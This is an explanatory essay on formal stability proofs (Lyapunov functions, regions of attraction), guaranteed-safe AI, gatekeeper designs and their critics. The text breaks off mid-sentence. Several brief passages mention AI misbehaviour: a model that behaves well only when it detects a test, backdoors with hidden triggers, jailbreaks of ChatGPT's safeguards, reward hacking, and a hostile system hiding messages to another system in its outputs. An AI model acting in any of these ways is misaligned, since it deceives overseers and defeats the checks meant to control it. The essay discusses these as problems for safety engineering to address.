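# Heuristic correction and provable guarantees in AI reliability: what formal stability claims can and cannot establish

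## What a stability proof says and what heuristic correction does

Engineers make AI systems reliable in two broad ways. One is heuristic correction, in which they run a system, record its failures, change it and run it again, without a theorem about untested cases. The other is a guarantee, a theorem proving that a class of failures cannot occur as long as certain assumptions hold. Heuristic correction is by far the more common. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, observe that most controllers that learn from data have no formal stability guarantee. Many researchers find that unsatisfactory for driving, robotics and power grids. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, hold that good measured performance is not enough in these areas. The dispute is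 over how much a proof adds when nobody can fully check its assumptions on the deployed system.

Stability proofs are among the oldest guarantees of this sort. They come from control theory, the study of systems that a controller adjusts using feedback, such as a room with a thermostat or an aircraft on autopilot.

### Stability and the region of attraction

Control theorists describe a system by its state, a list of numbers such as a pendulum's angle and speed, and a rule for how the state changes. The rule may be a differential equation or an update that turns the present state into the next one. This mathematical description of the controlled system and its surroundings is called the system model (the term doesn't refer to a neural network or language model). An equilibrium is a state that the system stays in unless something disturbs it. Control theorists usually shift the coordinates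 so that the desired equilibrium is at zero.

An equilibrium is stable if a system that starts near it stays near it. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, defines this precisely for an equilibrium at zero. For every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that a state starting within δ of zero remains within ε of zero at all later times. Asymptotic stability also requires the state to converge to zero from every start close enough to it. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare explain that a system near a point that is only stable may never reach it but will not diverge. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is only stable, since a nudge sets it swinging in a small arc forever, but friction makes it asymptotically stable.

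Convergence alone does not guarantee stability. Dahleh and colleagues describe a system in the plane, with dr/dt = r(1 − r) and dθ/dt = sin²(θ/2) in polar coordinates, where every trajectory except the one resting at the origin converges to the point r = 1, θ = 0. Yet a state that starts on the circle slightly past that point travels all the way around, reaching the opposite side of the circle before it returns. A robot arm that made such an excursion next to a person could injure them before it returned to the desired state.

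The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system returns to the desired state. If it includes every possible state, the system is globally stable. Tedrake (2024) remarks in *Underactuated Robotics* that most robots are not globally stable, and neither are people, who fall over if pushed hard enough. A useful proof about a walking machine would therefore show that it recovers from every push up to some size.

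### Lyapunov functions

Most nonlinear systems have no known formula for their trajectories, so one cannot prove they are stable by solving their equations. The Russian mathematician Alexandr Lyapunov introduced a method that avoids solving them in his 1892 doctoral thesis. Lecture slides from LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund, summarise the idea as saying that a system must be stable if it dissipates its total energy. To prove stability, one need only find an energy-like quantity and show that it decreases over time.

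A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state x, subject to three conditions in some region around the desired state:

- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region;
- V decreases along every trajectory, meaning that dV/dt < 0 at every x other than 0, or, for a system that moves in steps, that V(next state) < V(present state).

*LLM2Cert* (2026), a paper on having language models write such functions, sets out the standard theorem. The desired state is stable if V never increases, and asymptotically stable if V strictly decreases everywhere except at zero. For global stability, the conditions must hold at every state, and V must grow without limit as the state moves to infinity. Tedrake explains that without this last requirement, a trajectory could diverge to infinity while V kept decreasing.

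Dahleh and colleagues give the full proof that these conditions suffice. V is positive everywhere on a sphere of radius ε around zero, so it has a smallest value m there, which is also positive. V is continuous and equals zero at the centre, so it stays below m within some smaller ball. If the system starts anywhere in that ball, V never rises and so remains below m. The state therefore cannot reach the sphere, where V is at least m, which makes the system stable. If V strictly decreases, the state also converges to the desired one. If V instead levelled off at some value c above zero, the state would keep a certain distance from the centre, and between that distance and the sphere, V falls at no less than some fixed rate. V would eventually drop below zero, which is impossible. So V must go to zero, and the desired state is the only one where V is zero.

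The argument replaces a question about the infinite future with an inequality that one can check state by state, without following any particular trajectory. A function V that passes the check is a certificate, meaning that anyone who doubts the result can repeat the check without redoing the search that produced V.

Finding V can be difficult even for a simple machine. Tedrake takes the energy of a damped pendulum, kinetic plus potential, and finds that it changes at the rate −b(dθ/dt)², where b is the friction and dθ/dt the speed. That rate is never positive, so hanging straight down is stable. But it is zero whenever the pendulum pauses at the top of a swing, so the decrease is not strict and the simple theorem does not prove asymptotic stability. LaSalle's theorem, a refinement, can prove it by using the fact that the pendulum cannot stay at rest at such a pause. Dahleh and colleagues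 instead use a less obvious V that strictly decreases near the bottom. Failing to find a Lyapunov function therefore does not prove instability. The search can also be hard. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification...*, note that deciding asymptotic stability is in general NP-hard (no efficient method is known that always works) even when the controller contains a single artificial neuron.

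### A complete proof for one variable

Let y be the amount by which some quantity, say the speed of a motor, differs from its target, and let u be the correction that a controller applies. Take as the system model

dy/dt = −y + 2u.

Left alone, with u = 0, the error dies away by itself. To speed this up the designer feeds the error back with the opposite sign, u = −ky, where the positive number k is the gain. Substituting gives

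dy/dt = −y − 2ky = −(1 + 2k)y.

As a candidate Lyapunov function take V = y²/2. It is zero at y = 0 and positive everywhere else. By the chain rule its rate of change is y times dy/dt, so

dV/dt = −(1 + 2k)y².

For every positive k, this is negative at every y except zero. V also grows without limit as y does. All the conditions hold, so the loop is globally asymptotically stable, which means y returns to zero from any starting error.

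Solving this equation as a cross-check gives y(t) = y(0)e^(−(1 + 2k)t), so the error shrinks at rate 3 with k = 1 and at rate 21 with k = 10. In this equation a higher gain always makes the error shrink faster, and the proof puts no upper limit on k. However, in a fuller model that includes the fast dynamics this equation leaves out, a high enough gain destabilises the same loop.

The region of attraction was the entire line in that example, but Tedrake also works through one where it is only an interval. For dx/dt = −x + x³ and V = x²/2, the rate of change of V is −x² + x⁴, which is negative only when x is nonzero and between −1 and 1. Every start inside that interval leads back to zero. A start below −1 or above 1 diverges, because the cubic term outweighs the −x term that pulls the state towards zero. The general method is to find a set of the form "all x with V(x) ≤ c" on which V decreases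 throughout. The state cannot leave such a set without V rising, so the set lies inside the region of attraction, though it may be much smaller than the true region. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos train a neural network to serve as part of V in order to make the certified set larger.

### Two other things called stability

Machine learning uses "stability" in two further senses, both different from the one above. Learning theorists call an algorithm stable if replacing one training example barely changes the trained model's predictions. This property helps bound how much worse the model performs on new data than on its training data. It compares two hypothetical training runs and does not involve a state returning to equilibrium.

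Practitioners who train large networks call a run stable when the training error falls without blowing up. This usage is mathematically related to formal stability. Dahleh and colleagues set exercises that treat gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce an error function, as a dynamical system whose Lyapunov function is the error itself. In the simplest case, an error of qw²/2 for a single weight w, a step of size a multiplies the weight by (1 − aq). The weight shrinks towards zero if a is positive and below 2/q. If a is above 2/q, each step overshoots by more than the last and the run diverges. But the state in such a theorem is the list of weights, so the theorem shows only that the weights settle. Showing that the finished network keeps a vehicle in its lane requires a separate proof about the vehicle's state.

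### If A, then P for all x in X

Every result so far has the form "if assumptions A hold, then property P holds for every x in a set X." Li and colleagues build their verifier around a simple version of this task, which is to show that F(x) > 0 for all x in a box. For a stability proof, F is the amount by which V falls in one step.

A proof differs from even very dense testing because it holds for all points, including those between the samples. One can evaluate dV/dt at a million sample points and find it negative at each. Tedrake grants that this works up to a point, and that assumptions about smoothness could extend the result to the gaps. A verifier covers the gaps directly. In the cubic system, for example, it might need to show that x² − x⁴ is positive for every x from 0.8 to 0.9. On that interval x² is at least 0.64 and x⁴ is at most 0.6561, so the difference is at least −0.0161, which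 is too weak to prove that it is positive. If the interval is split at 0.85, the same method gives a lower bound of about 0.118 on the left half and 0.066 on the right, which proves that the difference is positive across the whole interval. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe does this with tighter, sloping bounds on functions that contain neural networks, and processes tens of thousands of pieces at a time.

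Proofs about software take the same form. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a joint project with the company Theorem, in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which criticises the project's choice of what to prove, each theorem concerns a small test program that calls the library, together with mathematical descriptions of the processor and the operating system.

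| Result | Assumptions A | Property P | Set X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor loop | dy/dt = −y + 2u exactly; u = −ky at every instant; k > 0 | y returns to 0 | every starting value |
| Cubic system | dx/dt = −x + x³ exactly | x returns to 0 | starts between −1 and 1 |
| Library test program | real processor and operating system behave as described | program ends normally, with no memory error or failed assertion | every input under 64 MB |

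Weaker assumptions A are easier to believe, but the proof then covers a smaller set X. Tedrake repeats the cubic example with dx/dt = −x + αx³, where α is known only to lie between 3/4 and 3/2. The same V still works, but the certified interval shrinks from |x| < 1 to |x| < √(2/3), or about 0.82. A start at 0.9 is safe if α is exactly 1 but runs away if α is close to 3/2.

### Four places where a gap can open

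A valid proof can still leave a system unsafe. The failure then lies in one of four joints between the theorem and the world.

The first connection is between the system model and reality. A system model is sound if it covers everything the real system can do. One can prove soundness for the neural part of a loop. Detailleur and colleagues describe a network by a set of equations and inequalities that encloses its behaviour. In the cruder cases, the set also includes outputs that the network would never produce, which makes a Lyapunov function harder to find but does not undermine the result. One cannot prove soundness for the motor, the air or the road, and must rely on measurement and physical judgement instead. Real behaviour that the equations omit is called neglected dynamics.

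The implementation gap is the step from the proof to the running program. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), which presents computer-checked proofs about rules for governing AI programs, states that the guarantees do not transfer if the software deviates from the formal description. Its evidence that the two agree is a test on more than 70,000 inputs with no disagreement, plus 36 conformance tests. This is decent evidence, but it comes from testing rather than proof. The size of the gap depends on what the engineers chose to verify. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) proves theorems about source code, so its readers must trust the compiler that turns the source into machine instructions. The library proofs concern the compiled machine code, which removes the compiler from the trusted base, the unproved components that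 must be correct for the result to mean what it appears to mean. Software that runs alongside the verified part can also fail. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes testing a verified compression program with random inputs and finding a memory error in the runtime beneath it.

The specification, the exact statement of the property to be proved, can also differ from what people want. In a small example built by Lim and colleagues, a library lets a program open a stream of data, read from it in chunks and close it. The test program opens the stream, reads once and closes it, and is proved never to crash. But the library limits each read by the total length of the stream instead of by what remains, so two reads of 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream run 16 bytes past the end. The proof is valid, but it covers only programs that read once.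 *SoK* (2026), a survey of security tools for zero-knowledge cryptography, warns of the extreme case, in which a proof of a vacuous or misstated theorem passes the checker and establishes nothing.

The last gap is between the proof and the proof checker. A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of something false. For a page of algebra like the motor example, the checker is a careful reader. The library proofs run to about 600,000 lines each and are checked by a small program, the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq. The reader therefore has to trust that kernel, the compiler that built it and the computer it ran on. According to the reference manual for Lean, another proof assistant, users must also trust that the imported libraries were written honestly. This is probably the narrowest of the four gaps in most projects, because people on many unrelated projects rely on the same few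 kernels and would notice a fault.

### Heuristic correction

In heuristic correction, engineers record where the system fails and change something they think will help. They then test the system again on the old failures, and preferably on new cases, and repeat the process until failures are rare enough or they run out of time.

A technician can tune the motor loop by hand without an equation. She raises the gain until the motor responds briskly, backs off a little when it overshoots and oscillates, and then tries it under a heavier load. If the motor becomes unstable at high gain, she finds out even if the equation predicts that it will be stable.

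Adversarial training applies the same cycle to image classifiers, which can change their answer when someone alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Developers search for such alterations, train the network to answer correctly on the ones they find, and search again on the updated network. The result is a measured accuracy against particular attacks. However well it has held up in practice, the method does not provide a certified radius, the size of input change within which the answer provably stays the same.

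With language models, the observers are often people. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a scoring model to the comparisons and adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Developers then repeat the process using new ratings and complaints. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so there is no inequality for a verifier to check.

Test results do support statistical conclusions about untested cases. If a system passes all of 10,000 tests drawn at random from the same distribution as the cases it will handle in use, then with 95 per cent confidence its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. This conclusion is also conditional, because it assumes the random draw. An attacker who picks the inputs breaks that assumption. Engineers also break it when they retest on the cases that guided their last repair, because those cases are no longer a random sample.

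The two methods can also share one loop. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos describe a family of techniques in which one program trains a candidate Lyapunov function on sample states and another searches a continuous region for states that violate the conditions. Each state it finds goes back into the training. Until the last round, this is heuristic correction by observing, changing and retesting. The loop produces a guarantee when the second program proves that the region contains no violating state, and that guarantee applies to the system model the engineers supplied.

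## The case for requiring proofs

Some researchers want proof to be a condition for deploying powerful AI systems, much as regulators demand evidence of safety before an aircraft carries passengers. They argue that tests cover too little. A test shows that a system behaved properly on one input, and a program that reads just 64 bytes has 2^512 possible inputs, a 155-digit number. Testing can't cover a noticeable fraction of them, but a proof can cover them all. *Position: Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI* (2025) holds that formal methods yield stronger trust than intuition, bug finding or benchmarking can.

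### How much a clean test record supports

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the cases it will meet, and engineers test it on n of those cases drawn at random. The chance that every test passes is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. If 10,000 tests all pass, p could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at that confidence level. A bound ten times lower requires ten times as many tests, and a single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

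The same calculation works for continuous operation, with hours in place of cases. Aircraft designers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To show that by testing alone, they would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. Running 100,000 copies in parallel would cut this to about three and a half years of non-stop operation, but the result would hold only for the version tested. Developers who ship an update every few weeks would have to start again each time, or argue on other grounds that the update changed nothing relevant.

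Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and they accept that testing supports some quantitative claims. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. By the formula above, the confidence in that claim is only about 63 per cent, and the 95 per cent upper bound is three failures per million miles. They also point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, in which case the earlier test miles would no longer represent the conditions the cars face.

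Engineers can get stronger bounds by reasoning about how a system is built. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components, such as a camera and a laser scanner both detecting pedestrians. If each fails at most once in 10,000 cases and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in 100 million. About 30,000 failure-free tests of each component would support this bound, while testing the pair directly would take 300 million. The smaller number of tests is enough only if the failures are independent, and thick fog could blind both sensors at once.

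Testing helps little against an adversary. Even a system that fails on only one input in a billion is unsafe if an attacker can find that input. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Or the model itself might detect the signs of a test and behave well only then.

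Dalrymple and colleagues also appeal to the history of engineering. By the figures they cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is better evidence for theory than for proof, because bridge engineers work with approximate models and add a margin for what the models miss. However, the paper proposes something fairly close to that practice.

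### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name Guaranteed Safe AI for a family of approaches that equip an AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee. Each approach needs three components:

- a world model, which is their term for the system model. It describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and it has to include every future effect that bears on safety. Where it cannot be exact, it should allow too much, never too little;
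- a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects in the terms of that model. It should encode how much risk society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the AI system meets the specification in that model. Outsiders must be able to audit the certificate.

The specification may be the hardest of these to supply. For example, a mathematical rule that an AI system must never take an action that could plausibly harm a human requires definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that neither is easy to define in general, although theoretical proposals exist. They suggest defining harm separately for each context, or using several specifications at once in case one is wrong. For a power grid, it might be enough to list the voltages and line loads that the system must never reach.

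The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification on every input. A weaker one is a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a limit, provided the estimate converges as the verifier gets more computing time. With finite computing time, the estimate may still be too low, so unlike a proof, it cannot rule out a higher probability of violation.

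Proponents would not require proofs for every program. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to show that their systems are safe, as the makers of nuclear plants and medical devices already do. They expect the need to become pressing when systems substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or begin to act autonomously. A regulator could express the requirement as a curve showing how many accidents per year society will tolerate at each level of severity.

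### Why the model need not be exact

Nobody has an exact mathematical model of the world, but proponents argue that a proof needs only a sound overapproximation, which is a model that covers everything the real system can do and may also allow things it never does. For example, the model might include only the claim that the temperature in a room will be less than 50 degrees, which can be true without being precise.

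Suppose that a battery in the room must never exceed 60 degrees, and that charging at the permitted rate warms it by at most 8 degrees above the surrounding air. If the air stays below its limit of 50 degrees, the battery stays below 58. If the engineers can guarantee only that the air stays below 55, the same reasoning gives a bound of 63 and the proof fails, although the battery may still be safe. Loosening a sound model can therefore make it too weak to prove safety, but won't make a false conclusion provable. A model that is too tight is dangerous because the real system may violate its assumptions. If the cooling breaks down and the air reaches 53 degrees, the theorem that assumed a limit of 50 no longer applies.

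Tedrake's cubic system with an uncertain coefficient is another model of this kind. More elaborate models give probabilities for some quantities, such as how often a sensor drops out, and only a range for others. The proof has to hold for every value in that range, however unlikely.

Proponents apply the idea to biology as well. Predicting how ill a virus would make a particular person would require simulating an impossible amount of detail. To guarantee that it cannot infect people at all, they argue, one need only model every pairing of a protein the virus encodes with a protein on the surface of human cells, and show that none could let the virus in. Because this check errs on the side of safety, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It is sound only if every route into a cell goes through such a pair, which biologists would have to establish because a verifier cannot.

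A model can be useful without being sound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that imitates the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot learned to play against people. But this approximation has no certified error bound, so a proof about the simulated robot would not carry over to the real one.

Critics such as Zac Hatfield-Dodds and Andrew Dickson doubt that anyone can build models that are both sound and tight enough to prove something useful about the systems that matter most. Proponents concede that they do not expect to produce a provably safe chatbot, because natural language is too open for anyone to define a safe conversation formally. They think their methods suit areas where the science is well understood and the dynamics are not chaotic, such as power grids and supply chains.

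A guarantee can also cover a limited period. An operator can approve a system for a week, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Engineers can vouch for a model of next week's electricity demand far more easily than for a model of the next decade's.

### Assumptions on paper

Proponents also reply that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world. A developer who relies on tests assumes, often without writing it down, that future inputs will resemble the test inputs and that the model does not behave differently when someone is watching. In a guarantee, the assumptions are part of the theorem, so a regulator or a competitor can read and dispute them. A formal specification also has a definite meaning that different people can inspect. By contrast, some developers train language models on a written list of principles, and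 it is hard to tell from the list how the trained model will behave.

Written assumptions are also useful during operation, because a runtime monitor can check them and switch to a backup controller when an assumption fails. The reply answers the objection that proofs depend on more assumptions than tests do, but it does not show that the written assumptions are true or that people can find all the ones that matter.

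Certificates could also help parties who distrust each other. Suppose two governments agree that no data centre may use more than a set amount of computation to train a model. If they relied on test reports, each would have to trust the other's testers or ask for commercially and strategically sensitive data. Either side could check a certificate for itself. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that reveals nothing except that a statement is true, could also keep the data private. Ammann adds in the 2026 programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* that the recipient needs good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system in question.

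### The gatekeeper

The interval method that settled the cubic system does not scale to a large language model, because the bounds widen from layer to layer until they exclude almost nothing. Steve Omohundro, one of the strongest advocates of proof, accepts that direct verification is unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. He and the physicist Max Tegmark propose leaving the network unverified and controlling what it can do by placing what they call a gatekeeper between the AI system and the world (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023, *Provably safe systems*).

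The AI system may run any computation, but before it can act, it must submit its proposed action or design with a proof that the proposal meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and lets the proposal through only if the proof is valid. If the system controls a machine, the specification includes the machine's safety limits. The arrangement works because checking a proof, like checking a Lyapunov function, is far easier than finding one. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) uses the term "certifiable machine learning" for AI systems that return a checkable certificate with each result.

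The design is attractive because the guarantee does not depend on the AI system's intentions. A model that behaves well only during tests still has to produce a valid proof before each action. The engineers also do not have to understand how the network works.

A hostile system could still exploit its freedom to choose among designs that meet the specification. It could pick one that carries a hidden message to another system, or one that is harmful in a way the specification doesn't cover. Proponents therefore want the AI system to also prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then only give that answer or decline, which limits its influence to one bit of information. This is a severe restriction, because most engineering problems have many acceptable solutions. A looser version limits how much information the choice among solutions can carry.

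Tegmark and Omohundro apply their proposal to a bioterrorism scenario described by the Center for AI Safety. In it, a terrorist group uses a highly capable AI system to design a virus, hires a laboratory to synthesise its DNA and assemble it, and disperses it with AI-controlled drones. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provably safe infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage. At the synthesis stage, for example, the machine would make only sequences on a list that a biosafety board had approved. It would only have to compare each request with the list, not predict which sequences are dangerous. Scientists who needed a new sequence would have to wait for approval, and the machine would have to withstand physical tampering.

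### Adversaries who search for the gap

Omohundro argues that any effective defence against powerful AI must use formal methods, though he does not claim that verification makes security easy. He reasons that a complex system without a proof of safety very probably has flaws, and that as AI systems become more powerful, they are likely to find and exploit them. Attacks would then come through whatever nobody has proved safe.

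Recent experience with software gives the premise some support. Anthropic says most software is riddled with bugs that AI can now easily find and exploit, and concludes that the standard defences are no longer enough. AI bug-finding tools help attackers as much as defenders. Proponents hope that proofs can end the race between the two, because a proof that a certain kind of bug is absent doesn't help an attacker.

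*Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* explains that a proof can also rule out many ways of subverting a system, even if the defender has not foreseen them. If a program provably never writes outside its own memory, every exploit that relies on such a write fails, including those nobody has invented yet. The article warns that this protection depends on which requirements people manage to write down.

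A capable adversary may attack the assumptions instead. Mechanical engineers have reliable models of how a steel beam bends, but someone who tampers with the beam's manufacture makes those models false. Proponents respond by extending the proof to lower levels of the system, modelling how an adversary could break the assumptions made above them. If an attacker can reach a system only through its network connection, proofs about the software may be enough. If the attacker can open the case, the proof also needs a model of the physical device, which Omohundro acknowledges goes beyond common practice. The argument from adversaries is therefore strongest for software, and it weakens as the model has to cover more means of access.

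In a comment on Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro proposes designing systems so that their safety can be formally verified. The halting problem is the theorem that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop. It is less of an obstacle under this approach, because engineers can discard a program they fail to verify and write another. But Omohundro expects that replacing the technology people already depend on will be very challenging, perhaps with great hardship and loss of life.

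### The cost of writing proofs

Until recently, the years of expert effort that formal verification required were reason enough to dismiss it for most software. Ammann notes that this effort has scaled poorly with the size of the system. But there was already evidence that verification was worthwhile. In HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, red teams made sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter. The formally verified components, including the small operating-system core seL4, withstood the attacks.

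AI is quickly making proofs easier to produce. On miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems written for proof checkers, the success rate of automated provers rose from 26 to 63 per cent in about a year, up to early 2025. Writing programs with proofs attached was still difficult then. *May June 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* (2025) covers CLEVER, a benchmark on which Lean checks every answer. Its designers excluded specifications that give away the implementation or that a trivial program would satisfy. Every method they tried, all based on leading language models of the time, struggled to achieve full verification.

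By October 2026, Claude had proved security properties for 123 existing libraries. This task differs from CLEVER, so the two results cannot be compared directly as measures of progress, but few people would have attempted it in mid-2025. Companies are taking up similar work. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Harmonic's AI agent Aristotle fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers, then proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Another company, SF-Tensor, is formalising the low-level language of NVIDIA's graphics chips in Lean so that it can prove that the code running on them is correct.

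Proof checkers may also provide better training feedback than tests. When developers train a model by rewarding it for passing tests, the model can learn to pass them without doing the task, a problem called reward hacking. Dalrymple argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that feedback from a trusted proof checker is much harder to exploit, because the model has to prove its code correct for all cases, not just the tested ones. A model could still exploit a badly written specification.

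As proofs take less work to produce, it becomes easier to argue for requiring them. In *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?*, Shafto, Ono and Kominers (2026) call for the United States to make mathematical verification a national mission.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is a British programme that Dalrymple founded. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the UK government, has put £59 million into it, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its organisers hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

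Both parts of the plan have changed. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon emerge without it, and that he probably would not have selected anyone. The £18 million set aside for that work went into tools for modelling and proof.

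ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications but let existing projects finish. Researchers on one of these projects interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. The programme had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA concluded that the pace of progress had proved this wrong. The programme's demonstrations now focus on cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices.

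Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director while he stayed on as technical adviser, set out the programme's new aims in May 2026. In her thesis, she judges that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the programme now aims to make society more resilient. This is a significant retreat from requiring proofs. The programme still intends to make guarantees cheap enough for people to adopt, but it no longer counts on governments agreeing to require them. Because the programme has moved into software, its first demonstrations will also mostly avoid the hardest modelling problems, those of physical systems, which Ammann plans to take on as the tools mature.

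The tools are meant for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. One is a database that can reject new entries that lack a valid proof, so every theorem it stores is true as long as the checker and its axioms are sound. For systems that contain neural networks, Ammann wants AI to search for certificates that a small trusted program can check with little computation, and gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example. As AI takes over the search for proofs, she expects the trusted base to consist increasingly of the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore also funds ways for people to review these, such as software that shows them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

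Ammann lists how much AI can help as an open question, since the answer depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI systems are. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof from an untrustworthy model, but it cannot detect whether a model that helped write the specification left something out.

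## The case for heuristic correction

People who defend heuristic correction rarely object to proofs themselves. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says he quite likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but he objects to papers that claim too much for it. He maintains Hypothesis, a Python testing library that about a million developers use. A developer who has written a sorting function might state the property that its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. The library then searches at random for a list that breaks this property. This is quick and doesn't require a full specification, but it covers only the inputs the library tries.

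### Weights, world models and tools

A proof about a neural network itself has to account for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Even a small language model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the weights as exact real numbers would simplify the proof, but computers store rounded numbers, and rounded arithmetic follows different rules. In the common double-precision format, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 comes out as 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 comes out as 1. A theorem about the idealised network may therefore be false for the one that runs. Hatfield-Dodds concludes that model weights are completely intractable to reason about.

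Omohundro concedes this for transformers, which is why he proposes the gatekeeper. The argument is strong against proofs about a large network, but it doesn't apply to proofs about the actions a gatekeeper allows.

However, Hatfield-Dodds has a separate objection to the world model those proofs need. People want to know whether an action will harm anyone, but a proof can only show that it does no harm in the model. Someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. That is hard because reality is complicated and partly unknown, which is also what made the safety question hard, so he thinks the proof only moves the difficulty to checking the model. He would rather the engineers did threat modelling directly, listing what worries them and asking why each thing would or wouldn't happen.

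His example is the DNA synthesis machine in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal. He takes them to want a machine that proves each sequence safe for humans before making it, and compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He says that about 40 per cent of the RNA in humans is unknown and that the proof would also require quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art. Omohundro replied that they had proposed only the biosafety board's whitelist, not such a proof.

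The whitelist answers the example but concedes much of the original claim. The proof now shows only that the machine makes nothing outside the list, and the board has to judge what is safe from experiments and experience. Hatfield-Dodds's reading was reasonable, because Tegmark and Omohundro did write that AI would produce only biochemical designs that were "provably safe for humans".

Some advocates want developers to build verified software tools instead of general AI. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports such tools but gives two reasons why they can't replace work on AI safety. They are uncompetitive, because explicitly written software won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best, and someone will still have to deal with the risks of using machine learning there. They are also unstable, because once a tool is public, a user can turn it into an agent with a trivial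 loop that asks for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, carries out the answer and asks again.

Omohundro answers that people can keep using machine learning if gatekeepers block any command that lacks a proof. This stops the loop only on machines that have gatekeepers. It also limits the model to problems that someone can state formally, and another critic has asked what share of economically valuable work those problems make up.

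Hatfield-Dodds has since complained that advocates are inconsistent. They argue that guarantees are feasible by pointing to well-understood, closed domains and excluding natural language, but they argue that guarantees matter because current and near-future AI needs them. He grants that different people often make the two claims. Ammann avoids the inconsistency by limiting her claims to areas such as power grids and software, but this leaves the safety of chatbots to heuristic correction.

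### Bodies, minds and missing data

Andrew Dickson similarly argues that a proof works on a system of symbols with fully specified rules, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for biology or society. Predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the virus and the body together over years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a cell of two billion atoms. They chose a minimal cell because a human one would have been too hard to simulate, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

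Social effects are even harder to model, because a modeler wouldn't know whose beliefs to include. Whether a chatbot's answer misinforms anyone depends on who passes it on and to whom, and even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

Even with complete rules, a simulation would need a starting state. Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes, and people would still have to proofread the map.

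Dickson does expect formal methods to remain useful, as they were for the Perseverance rover. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of a Mars mission's risk of failure. The tool offered no guarantee about the other risks, such as the physics of landing or a faulty transistor.

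Proponents reply that Dickson asks for exact prediction where a sound overapproximation would do. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring. If x is its distance from the rest position, v its speed, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring, then the energy

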